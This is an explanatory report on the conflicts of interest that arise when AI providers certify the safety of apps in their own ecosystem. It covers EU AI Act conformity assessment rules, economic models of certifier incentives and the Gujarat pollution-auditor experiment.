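# Conflicts of interest when AI providers certify the safety of their own ecosystem

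## Conformity assessment and who performs it for AI

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product meets the legal or published requirements for it. In the European Union, toys, medical devices and many other goods go through it before sale. Depending on the product, the maker does the assessment alone or pays an outside organisation to do it. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, extends this system to AI. It also brings in a long-standing problem, which is that buyers have reason to discount an approval if whoever grants it earns money from the product. AI providers are the companies that develop AI models or systems and market them under their own names. The problem is acute for large providers because the same company can sell a model, host the applications that others build on it, and vouch for the safety of those applications.

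Suppose a small application developer builds a symptom checker on a large provider's model. The app asks people about their complaints and tells them whether to see a doctor. Customers buy it in the provider's store, which lists only apps that carry the provider's own safety badge. A subscription costs €10 a month, of which the store keeps €2 and the developer pays the provider another €3 to use the model. The provider therefore earns €5 a month from each subscriber as long as the app keeps its badge, and nothing if its own reviewers reject the app.

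The provider makes the model, sells the developer access to it, runs the store and assesses the app. Assessing alone creates no conflict of interest; a university hospital with no share in the proceeds could do the same work. Selling access and running the store create one when the same company also assesses the app, because income from both depends on approval. Making the model adds a less direct stake. If the reviewers find that the app tells people with chest pain to rest at home, they may have found a fault in the model, which the provider sells to many other customers. The conflict can also favour rejection, since a provider with its own symptom checker gains from turning down a good rival. The same conflicts arise across the provider's whole ecosystem, meaning its own products and the outside applications that run on its model or reach customers through its store.

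A conflict of interest exists when someone has to judge on other people's behalf and gains from one of the possible answers. It begins when the parties sign their contracts, before anyone has judged anything. Bias, fraud and incompetence each need separate proof. Reviewers are biased if their verdicts in fact favor the provider, which usually comes to light only when a second, independent assessor repeats the measurement (a back-check). They commit fraud if they know about the chest-pain advice and approve the app anyway. They are incompetent if they do not know how to test medical advice, in which case they would have missed the fault no matter who paid them. Any of these can lead to a false approval, which is an approval for a product that does not meet the requirements. A false approval alone therefore does not show which of them caused it, and a conflict of interest does not establish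 that any approval was wrong.

### From legal requirements to checks after sale

EU product laws share a template from 2008, the New Legislative Framework. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) traces how the AI Act fits into it. All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks and monitors the organisations that assess products.

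Conformity assessment starts with requirements that lawmakers write in general terms. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, these include risk management, the quality of training and test data, technical documentation and cybersecurity. They specify the required result but not how to achieve it. The Act, as consolidated by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines conformity assessment as demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils these requirements.

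Harmonised standards, which the European Commission orders from the private standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, supply the method for assessing conformity. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. The Commission ordered the AI standards in May 2023, and a first draft, prEN 18286, went out for public consultation on 30 October 2025. It describes how a provider should run its quality management system, the set of internal procedures for designing, testing and documenting its products. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the presumption takes effect only after the standards bodies adopt the text and the EU's Official Journal cites it.

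Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, object that large companies dominate the committees that draft the standards, while civil society groups and academics often have only observer status. If that is right, companies help write the standards against which they are later assessed. The paper recommends mandatory third-party audits. Two of its nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing and certification company, so the recommendation would enlarge their employer's market. That is a conflict of interest in the sense above, but it does not refute the paper's argument.

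In a self-declaration, which the AI Act calls internal control, the manufacturer alone examines the product and declares that it conforms. Alternatively, the manufacturer pays a notified body to assess the product before sale. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a member state has designated to do such assessments. The 2008 template contains eight procedures for lawmakers to choose from, lettered A to H, which divide the work differently between the manufacturer and the outside assessor. Some also allow an accredited in-house body, which is an assessor inside the manufacturer's own organisation.

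After a positive result, the provider applies the CE marking. Under the AI Act, the provider uses this marking to "indicate" that its system conforms. The marking is therefore the provider's own statement, whichever assessment procedure came before it, and does not by itself mean that an outsider checked the system. Once the product is on sale, it is subject to market surveillance, in which national authorities check products and can demand documents, inspect premises and order a withdrawal or recall. For a self-declared product, this may be the first time any outside authority examines it.

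Notified bodies have supervisors of their own. Each member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, which assesses and monitors private assessors. A notifying authority, again a public one, designates those that qualify and notifies the Commission and the other member states. Both kinds of authority go on monitoring the assessors after admitting them to the trade. They do not hand out the work, though: as a rule the maker chooses the notified body, signs the contract and pays the bill. Legal scholars have criticised the AI Act for leaving assessment to private organisations with contracts of this kind, as Jacobs and colleagues note. (Whether such an organisation is liable to people who suffer from a wrong certificate is a separate matter.)

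### Which AI systems need an assessment at all

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices. This second route applies only if that law already requires an outside assessment of the product. Jacobs and colleagues criticise this condition because it ties an AI system's risk class to categories in older laws that were written for other dangers. A product that those laws treat as harmless can stay outside the high-risk class even if the AI in it is risky.

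Providers have a good deal of influence over whether their systems are classed as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities may ask for the documentation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of July 2026, kept this arrangement and reduced the information that providers must register.

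The same law redefined "safety component", again relying partly on the provider's own description. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law) let the provider determine that purpose. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger health or safety, whatever purpose the provider stated. Even so, the company that would have to undergo an assessment is the first to judge whether one is required.

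### The routes under the amended Act

No provider has to carry out a high-risk assessment under the AI Act yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but weeks before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official form of the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI under the product laws in Annex I. The legislators' reasons were that the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Systems on the market before the relevant date stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A symptom checker that went on sale in July 2028 and was updated every few weeks could therefore avoid the AI Act's assessment for some time, depending on which updates count as a significant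 change.

*Article 43*, in the European Commission's edition, prescribes internal control for the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which make up most of the list, and gives notified bodies no part in the procedure. (The Commission's page still shows the article's old third paragraph, on products, which the 2026 law replaced.) Annex VI, *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, assigns every step to the provider. The provider must verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verify that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

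In *Recital 125* (European Commission edition), the legislators acknowledge that the complexity and risks of high-risk AI make it important to develop assessment by notified bodies. However, they limit such assessment, "at least in an initial phase", because of the current experience of professional certifiers in product safety and the different nature of the risks. Providers should therefore, as a general rule, assess such systems under their own responsibility, with biometrics as the exception. This argument is about capacity, and the worry is fair, since certifiers who know lifts and pacemakers may have little idea how to examine software that ranks job applicants. But the recital gives no reason to think that providers will judge their own systems impartially, and it does not discuss their incentives.

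The AI Act also treats the arrangement as provisional. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses by a delegated act, a secondary rule that it adopts without a full new law. It must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Its current mandate runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Since internal control becomes compulsory only in December 2027, the Commission would have about twenty months of experience with it before the first mandate ends.

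Biometric systems (point 1 of Annex III) follow a different rule. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that can stand in for them, may choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise, including when none exist, it must use a notified body. Outside assessment therefore becomes optional once standards are available and the provider applies them in full. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body, so the provider faces a public assessor it did not choose. In all other biometric cases, the provider may choose any notified body.

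*Annex VII*, in the European Commission's edition, sets out how a notified body assesses a provider's application. The provider must first declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which stops it from trying several at once. The notified body then assesses the quality management system and examines the AI system's technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires this. It may ask the provider for more evidence or more tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after exhausting every other reasonable means. It then issues a certificate or a refusal with detailed reasons. After certification, it carries out periodic audits, and the provider must report any change that could affect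 compliance.

This is far more than internal control requires. Still, most of the evidence comes from the provider, and a notified body that is satisfied with the provider's tests does not have to run any itself. The procedure therefore depends on the notified body's willingness to find fault with a customer's tests.

For products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. The two 2017 regulations on medical devices have their own procedures instead of the lettered ones. The 2026 amendment added a requirement that assessments under product law include the quality management system, with the surveillance and periodic audits of Annex VII.

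The amendment otherwise confirmed manufacturers' freedom under some product laws to do without an outside assessor if they have applied harmonised standards. They keep that option when the product contains high-risk AI, provided they have also applied standards or common specifications for all of the AI Act's requirements. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may limit the corresponding AI Act requirements there. Machinery has joined vehicles in Section B of Annex I. The AI Act prescribes no conformity assessment of its own for that section, and each sector's own laws must incorporate the Act's requirements.

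Notified bodies that already assess medical devices or other Section A products may also assess the AI in them if their existing notification covered some of the AI Act's conditions for notified bodies. They have until 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules start, to apply for designation under the AI Act itself.

### The symptom checker under these rules

The AI Act uses "provider" for anyone who puts an AI system on the market under their own name, so the small developer is the provider of the finished symptom checker and the large company is the provider of the model inside it. If the app is a medical device in a class that needs outside assessment, the developer must take it to a notified body. If it is a device that its maker may assess alone, Annex I does not make it high-risk. If the app is neither a device that needs outside assessment nor an Annex III use, the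 AI Act requires no conformity assessment, and the store's badge may be the only safety assessment customers see.

The badge has no standing as a conformity assessment in any of these cases. Only bodies designated under the AI Act may carry out third-party assessments, and the company that markets the system is responsible for internal control. A store operator that approves someone else's app is doing neither. Its badge is a private label issued under its own rules, and the Act's detailed rules on certificates, refusals and audits do not apply to it.

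The large provider still matters to the official assessment because the developer of a high-risk system cannot document a model it did not build. The amended Article 25 requires the model's supplier and the developer to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the developer will get, and breaches can now lead to fines. If another company turns a provider's general system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The provider can avoid this second duty by stating clearly, for example in its terms of use, that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so in some cases it can withhold its files from another company's assessor.

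### Applications that a provider builds on its own model

Article 75, as the European Union amended it, gives the AI Office sole charge of supervising applications built on a general-purpose model, one that can serve many different tasks, when the same company makes both the model and the application. This also applies when the two come from different companies in the same group. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can inspect premises, order access to systems, and impose fines.

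The exceptions are broad. National authorities still supervise AI systems related to products under Annex I, systems in critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems of police, border authorities and financial institutions. Separately, the AI Office supervises any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

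When a high-risk system overseen by the AI Office needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is also responsible for that assessment. The provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the task immediately if it performs badly. The provider pays the notified body's costs directly.

Normally the provider both chooses and pays the notified body, so a notified body with a reputation for strictness risks losing customers. Under Article 75 the provider still pays, but on a plain reading the Commission chooses the assessor, so a notified body that wants more of this work has to please the Commission. Proposals for other arrangements would also change who pays.

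Few systems will go through this assessment. Among applications that a provider builds on its own model, the exception for Annex I products excludes medical devices and toys, and systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III need only internal control. That leaves biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied the standards or have opted for outside assessment. The AI Office will supervise a chatbot company that sells its own software for sorting job applicants, but the company will still assess the software itself.

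If a provider built a symptom checker on its own model, national authorities would still supervise it as a medical device, and the provider would choose the notified body. If the app were part of a designated very large platform, the AI Office would supervise it and the Commission would appoint the notified body, because the exception for Annex I products covers only systems that share a developer with their model. It is less clear whether an outside developer's app counts as part of such a platform if it is only sold through the platform's store.

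## What economic theory predicts when the certifier profits from approval

The AI Act determines who assesses a system, who picks the assessor and who pays. What an assessor does after finding a fault is a separate question, which economists have studied for decades, mostly in credit rating agencies and auditors. Much of their work can be reduced to a comparison of two amounts of money.

### The approval inequality

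A certifier is any body whose approvals other people rely on, including a provider that reviews apps for its own store. Suppose a certifier has tested a product and knows that it is unsafe. Let m be the certifier's gain from approving the product rather than refusing it, p the chance that someone later traces the error to the certifier, and L the loss it then suffers through damages, fines and lost business. If it cares only about money, it approves when

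m > p × L.

Suppose an outside certifier would earn €40,000 in fees from the certificate and later audits, and a scandal would cost it €1 million. A provider assessing the same product, the symptom checker, might gain €100,000, which is €5 a month from about 1,700 subscribers for a year. But a scandal would also hurt sales of the provider's other products, so its loss, L, is €10 million.

| Certifier | m | p | L | p × L | Decision |
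|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside certifier | €40,000 | 2% | €1 million | €20,000 | Approves |
| Provider | €100,000 | 2% | €10 million | €200,000 | Refuses |
| Provider, error harder to trace | €100,000 | 0.5% | €10 million | €50,000 | Approves |

At 2%, the provider is the stricter assessor even though it gains more from approval. It would be laxer if its errors were harder to trace than the outside certifier's. For example, if p is 5% for the outside certifier and 0.5% for the provider, the outside certifier refuses and the provider approves. Self-certification can therefore be stricter or laxer than paid outside certification.

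A lot depends on who bears the harm, because L counts only the certifier's own losses. If the app tells a man having a heart attack to rest and he dies, his family's loss counts toward L only to the extent that a court ruling or public outcry causes the certifier losses too.

It also matters whether anyone can trace the harm. Someone has to suffer it, connect it with the app rather than the illness, and show that the reviewers knew. If the chances of these steps are 20%, 50% and 20%, the chance of all three, p, is 2%. If the last chance is only 5%, p falls to 0.5%. Harm from medical advice is hard to trace because a dead patient's family may never learn what the app advised. Defects in car parts are much easier to trace. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out in *Certification and Market Transparency* that these defects show up in use, so a certifier that cheats on the tests will probably get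 caught.

### Reputation and the threat of capture

The usual reply to the inequality is that L is enormous, because nobody pays for a certificate from a discredited certifier. Strausz (2004), *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, a working paper published as an article in 2005, derives the conditions under which this is enough to keep the certifier honest. In the model, a new producer arrives in each period with one good of quality between 0 and 1. Buyers learn the true quality only after using the good. The certifier can inspect it at a cost c and report honestly for a fee f, or offer the producer a top grade in return for a bribe. Buyers who discover a false grade never trust the certifier again.

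Uncertified goods sell for f in this market, so a false top grade raises a bad producer's price from f to 1, and the producer will pay up to 1 − f for it. Bribes often take roundabout forms, such as extra consulting work, so only a fraction λ of their value reaches the certifier. With some rearranging, Strausz's condition for honesty is

λ(1 − f) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2f)(f − c).

The left side is m. The right side is L, the value today of all future honest work. In L, 1 − 2f is the share of producers who buy certification, f − c is the profit on each, and δ is the weight the certifier gives to next period's money compared with this period's. Strausz assumes that buyers always find out, so p equals 1 and drops out.

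Even then, the certifier may not stay honest. If inspection costs nothing and bribes keep their full value (c = 0, λ = 1), the most profitable fee is 0.25, and at that fee the certifier stays honest only if δ is at least 0.857. Raising the fee to 0.29 lowers this threshold to 0.854, because a higher fee reduces the bribe that producers will offer. Honest certification may therefore require fees above the monopoly level. It is also easier to sustain when a single certifier has all the future business to lose.

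Strausz then considers producers who stay in the market and certify their own goods. If n producers take turns selling, a lie doesn't hurt a producer until its next turn, n periods later. The lowest δ at which they stay honest is 0.816 with two producers, 0.874 with three and 0.960 with ten. Under the same assumptions as before, an outside certifier stays honest at a δ as low as 0.854, so it can help when there are three or more producers. A single lie earns the certifier only one producer's bribe but puts its future business with all of them at risk.

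By this reasoning, a large AI provider that reviews thousands of outside apps has an advantage over a small developer vouching for its own, since one scandal could discredit every badge the provider has issued. However, a provider that earns money from sales doesn't need an indirect bribe, so λ is close to 1. Strausz's example of that extreme is Sony Pictures, which paid a $325,000 fine in 2002 for inventing favourable reviews of its films. More importantly, if the fault lies in the model, hiding it protects income from every app built on that model. The gain from lying then grows with the number of customers, unlike in Strausz's model, and this makes the argument for concentrating certification in one place much weaker.

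The certifier may also skip the test and never learn of the fault. Strausz allows for this, since the certifier in his model makes its offer before spending anything on inspection. He cites a German laboratory that ran 40,000 unreliable BSE tests on cattle, mainly to cut costs. Not knowing about the fault can also reduce p if courts and customers punish only certifiers that knew.

Strausz warns that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act may increase the threat of capture. This 2002 US law separated auditing from consulting after the accounting firm Andersen had approved Enron's false accounts, and he argues that the separation reduces the future income that an honest auditor stands to lose. But this holds only for income that doesn't depend on the verdict. Consulting income that a client would withdraw after an unfavorable audit belongs in m, so removing it makes the auditor more honest. Certification fees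 from the customer under review also add to m, while fees from other customers add to L, so a certifier with hundreds of small customers is in a safer position than one with a few large ones.

### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Credit rating agencies had a few large customers. In one sample of bonds backed by risky mortgages, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that 12 firms accounted for 80% of the business. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, a working paper published as an article in 2012, cite the figure and build a model in which the issuer of an investment pays for its rating. An agency sets its fee, gets a private and imperfect signal of whether the investment is good, and shows its report to the issuer. The issuer pays only if it wants the report published, so a bad report earns the agency nothing. If the investment defaults, investors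 find out whether the agency lied, and ignore it from then on. (The authors call this last assumption "somewhat extreme".)

Their first result is the approval inequality, in which the agency inflates its rating when the fee exceeds the expected cost to its reputation. That cost is the agency's future profits multiplied by the chance that its bad signal was right and by the chance that a bad investment defaults. In the model, m depends on how many investors take ratings at face value rather than understanding the agency's incentives. The more of these trusting investors there are, the more an inflated rating is worth. In a boom, investors are more trusting and defaults are rarer, which raises m and lowers p together. More accurate tests have an ambiguous effect, because they make a good rating more valuable to trusting investors but also make a default more likely to expose an inflated rating.

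Issuers can also shop for ratings, which does harm even if every agency is honest. Suppose two certifiers each mistakenly pass 20% of unsafe products, independently of each other. A maker that tries both and publishes only the better result gets an unsafe product approved 36% of the time. Bolton and colleagues find that, because of such shopping, two agencies produce a worse outcome than one over a broad range of cases, even though two reports contain more information. When they extend the model to two periods, a single agency always produces the better outcome.

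Vehicle inspection provides good evidence of such shopping. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Leniency rose with each extra rival up to the sixth, and new stations became lenient more readily than established ones. The data are observational, so drivers in crowded areas might simply own cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues consider this very unlikely, and they show that competition increased leniency most for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. The inequality predicts this pattern, because p is lowest for those cars. The stations' m was mainly the customer's future service and repair work, worth thousands of dollars a year, rather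 than the price of the test.

Bolton and colleagues consider three remedies. Charging the fee in advance, whatever the verdict, removes the reward for inflating a rating. Compulsory publication of every rating stops issuers from hiding bad ones. The third remedy is official oversight of methods, because an agency that has already been paid may work carelessly. Advance payment, however, removes only the fee from m. An inspection station would still want the repair work, a notified body would still want the maker to return with its next product, and a provider would still want its share of the subscriptions. The AI Act's ban on applying to two notified bodies at once only partly prevents shopping, since a provider can still pick a lenient body from the start.

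Competition may have the opposite effect on companies that vouch for their own products. Bolton and colleagues summarise their 2007 paper on banks that advise investors about the banks' own products, in which competition reduced the temptation to oversell because informative advice helped each bank distinguish its products from its rivals'. If that carries over to AI, competition among providers would help buyers even though competition among certifiers would harm them.

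### How much an honest certifier reveals

A certifier can tell buyers very little without lying. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier earns most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Suppose products are worth anything from €0 to €100 to buyers, who assume that a product without a certificate is worth nothing. The certifier gives the same certificate to every seller who pays. Certified products are worth €50 on average, so they sell for €50, and the certifier can charge sellers nearly that much while telling buyers almost nothing about quality.

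A store that lists only apps with its own badge is in a similar position. An app without the badge earns nothing there, and every app on sale has the badge, so customers cannot use it to tell a careful symptom checker from one that barely passed.

Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. This result differs from the work on shopping because his certifiers commit to a disclosure rule, so rivals can compete by being more informative, whereas rating agencies in the model of Bolton and colleagues can break their word. Stahl and Strausz point out that Lizzeri's certifier charges the same fee whatever the certificate says, and that full disclosure would maximise its profit if it could charge more for better certificates.

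Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, distinguish between revealing what a seller already knows and learning something new by testing, which Lizzeri's model combines. In their model, sellers are only partly informed about their own products. A monopoly certifier can get sellers to reveal everything they know by offering certificates at different prices, since a seller's choice of certificate shows how good it believes its product to be. But the certifier supplies too little new test data, even though testing costs it nothing in the model. If the cheap certificate came with a revealing test, sellers of good products would buy it and rely on the test to show their quality, so the certifier would have to cut its prices to keep them buying the expensive one. In the paper's main example, the certifier runs no informative tests. This result is worrying for AI because developers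 are often unsure how their own products will behave, and a certificate that conveys only what they believe does not reduce that uncertainty.

### Whether the buyer or the seller should pay

Stahl and Strausz argue that sellers should pay for certification, even though a certifier paid by buyers would work for the people at risk. Their model has one seller, who knows whether the product is good or bad, and one buyer, who does not. If the seller pays, only a seller with a good product buys a certificate, so the buyer can infer that an uncertified product is bad. If the buyer pays, she orders a test only some of the time, and a seller with a bad product sometimes risks asking a high price for it. A buyer who is already sure needs no test, so the certifier profits from her uncertainty and sets its price to keep the market as opaque as possible. At any price between the certifier's cost and the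 monopoly price, society is better off when the seller pays.

The result depends on conditions that matter here. The model assumes that certifiers are honest, and Stahl and Strausz say that switching to buyer payment makes sense if capture is significantly worse when sellers pay. The model also assumes that certification is voluntary. Where the law requires a certificate before sale, every product has one, so buyers cannot learn anything from its absence. Buyer payment can also be better when a subsidy brings the price of tests below cost. Stahl and Strausz give the example of consumer organisations such as Germany's Stiftung Warentest, which used to order test products from manufacturers but now buys them off the shelf because it caught manufacturers tampering with the samples.

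Having buyers order the certification can work better once a model includes the certifier's effort. In *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013) assume that nobody can observe how hard a rating agency works. Ratings then contain more errors when the rated firm orders them than when investors do. Both arrangements still produce more errors than would be best for society, and investors order too many ratings. This assumption seems more relevant to AI, because an application developer or its customers would find it just as hard to see how thoroughly a reviewer had tested an app.

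How the certifier charges may matter less than regulators hope. Pollrich and Strausz (2023) show in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* that a certifier required to charge a flat fee can earn just as much by making its certificates vaguer. Trade stays efficient, but buyers know less about what they are getting. The model leaves out misconduct, so the result does not contradict the case for advance payment as a remedy for inflated ratings. It does show that a rule on fees needs to be paired with a rule on what the certificate must disclose.

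### The case for assessment by the provider

*Intermediaries Revisited* (Barnett, 2011) questions the general assumption that the profit motive keeps certifiers accurate. That assumption is more plausible than usual for an AI provider. Its reviewers can examine the model directly, which a notified body can do only as a last resort, and they can search the usage logs. If a symptom checker gives dangerous advice to one user in a thousand, a few hundred test questions will probably miss it, but a search of the logs might find it. The provider also has a valuable brand to protect, and it can remove an app from its store within hours.

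The approval inequality, however, assumes that the certifier already knows about the fault. Better access helps a provider find faults but gives it no additional reason to act on them. Access also affects p, and whether it raises or lowers p depends on who else has access. If only the provider holds the logs, outsiders can hardly prove what the app told a patient or when the reviewers learned of it. But if a regulator or court can obtain the logs, they are evidence of what the provider knew.

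The brand argument concerns L, but L affects the provider's decision only in proportion to p. A company with a lot to lose also has a strong motive to make its errors harder to trace. The provider in the table refuses the product when p is 2%, but would gain €50,000 by approving it if p were 0.5%. It could therefore spend up to €50,000 on lowering p to 0.5% without losing money, for instance by enforcing terms of use that forbid outside testing. It could also spend the money on making the product safer. Both would reduce the number of scandals, so an outsider who sees only that number cannot tell which the provider did.

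Piccolo and Shapiro (2022), in *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, show that trading in credit risk exposes rating errors through the price, which gives rating agencies a reason to be accurate. They find that this effect is specific to credit markets. Nobody trades the risk that a symptom checker gives bad advice, so there is no such price to expose a certifier's errors.

The provider's power to remove an app probably limits harm, and a notified body would find this advantage the hardest to match. But it also makes a doubtful approval less risky for the provider. If the provider expects quick removal to cut its loss from €10 million to €4 million, then at a 2% probability of harm its expected loss (p × L) falls from €200,000 to €80,000. A product it would have refused becomes worth approving, provided it still expects to earn the €100,000. Once harm has occurred, the provider also has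 a reason to delay, because removing the app may draw attention to the original mistake. The provider's advantages in knowledge and speed seem real, but they protect users reliably only if someone outside the company can see the same records.

### When the store owner sells a rival app

So far, the provider has gained from every approval. That changes if it also sells its own symptom checker for €10 a month and keeps the whole price. Ignoring running costs, it earns €5 from each subscriber to the outside developer's app but loses €10 for each one who would otherwise have bought its own. If more than half of the outside app's subscribers would have done so, the provider makes more money by refusing the app, even if it is perfectly safe. Because an app that never goes on sale cannot hurt anyone, the threat of a safety scandal does not discourage the provider from refusing it.

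The provider treats its own app the opposite way. Suppose both apps have the same fault and would attract the same number of subscribers, and p × L is €150,000. If the outside app is worth €100,000 to the provider and its own app is worth €200,000, the provider refuses the first and approves the second. A high refusal rate can therefore make a store look strict even when it is lenient towards its own products.

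Wrongful refusals may be discovered more often than false approvals, because a rejected developer knows about the decision and has reason to complain. The motive for a refusal is harder to prove, because the provider can always say it acted for safety. To check that claim, an outsider would have to put the rejected app and an approved one through the same tests.

### What theory cannot settle

All the euro figures above are invented, and different figures could make the same provider either the safest assessor available or the worst. Theory identifies the quantities that matter but not their real sizes.

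The gain m is the easiest to estimate, since much of it is in contracts, fee schedules and revenue shares. Estimates of L can draw on liability rulings, insurance premiums and a few large collapses such as Andersen's, although these mostly concern certifiers that got caught. The chance of getting caught, p, is the hardest to estimate, because errors that nobody has traced appear in no record. Researchers have to find such errors themselves, by repeating a certifier's measurements or by submitting products they know to be faulty.

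The models also treat the certifier as a single decision-maker, so they offer little guidance on whose m and L to count. A reviewer on a fixed salary may gain nothing from an approval, while a sales manager may collect a bonus this year for a decision that costs the company millions after the manager has left. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing who chooses and pays the assessor and measuring the effect on verdicts, as one did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

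## Experiments that changed who chooses and pays the assessor

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as a European manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body. The auditor visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported the readings to the plant and the regulator.

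Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the plants and the auditors all considered the readings unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

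### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year test of a different arrangement, which they ran with the regulator at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these plants, 233 were randomly assigned to a treatment group, and the other 240 stayed under the old rules as a control group.

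The researchers assigned an auditor at random to each plant in the treatment group, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

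Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at a sample of control plants. The auditors there did not know this might happen, so the visits showed how the old system normally worked.

Auditors reported that 93% of the control plants were below the legal limit for dust, 150 milligrams per cubic metre. They put 73% of the plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The back-checks put only 19% in that band and found 59% above the limit. If the plants had been cutting their emissions just enough to comply, the back-check readings would have clustered in the same band. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up numbers. Some of the invented readings were even higher than the plant's actual emissions, because it was cheaper to report a narrow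 pass than to measure a clean plant properly.

The pattern held across all the pollutants. These percentages follow from the paper's main estimates:

| Readings within the legal limit | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old rules, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The treatment reduced that share by about 80%. Honest measurement errors should fall on both sides of the limit and roughly cancel out, so they are unlikely to explain a 29-point gap.

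About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

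The share of readings within the limit barely rose because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up less than 10% of the regulator's responses to readings just above the limit, but more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit.

### Why it matters that some auditors worked in both groups

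Auditors volunteered for the treatment group, so the more honest or more skilled ones might have been more likely to sign up. If so, the experiment would have compared good auditors with bad ones and shown little about incentives. But nine audit firms worked in both groups in the first year and 15 did in the second, so each of these firms can be compared with itself across the two groups.

The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a treatment plant than at a control plant. The difference across all auditors was 15 points, so selection does not explain the result. Nor does incompetence, since a firm that measured properly for one client could have done so for another. (When the researchers set the same-firm comparison against the back-checks, the estimate points the same way but is no longer statistically significant, partly because it rests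 on far fewer readings.)

About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, which could also have distorted the results. But the share was similar in both groups, and correcting statistically for the missing audits left the main findings largely unchanged.

### Why the four changes cannot be separated

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or pay for accuracy. In the approval inequality, random assignment and central payment reduce what an auditor gains from a false report, and back-checks raise the chance of getting caught. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubt that some parts would have worked alone. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better audits. Back-checks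 would be less effective if a reputation for leniency still won customers, and an assigned auditor would still skip the tests if the fee were too small.

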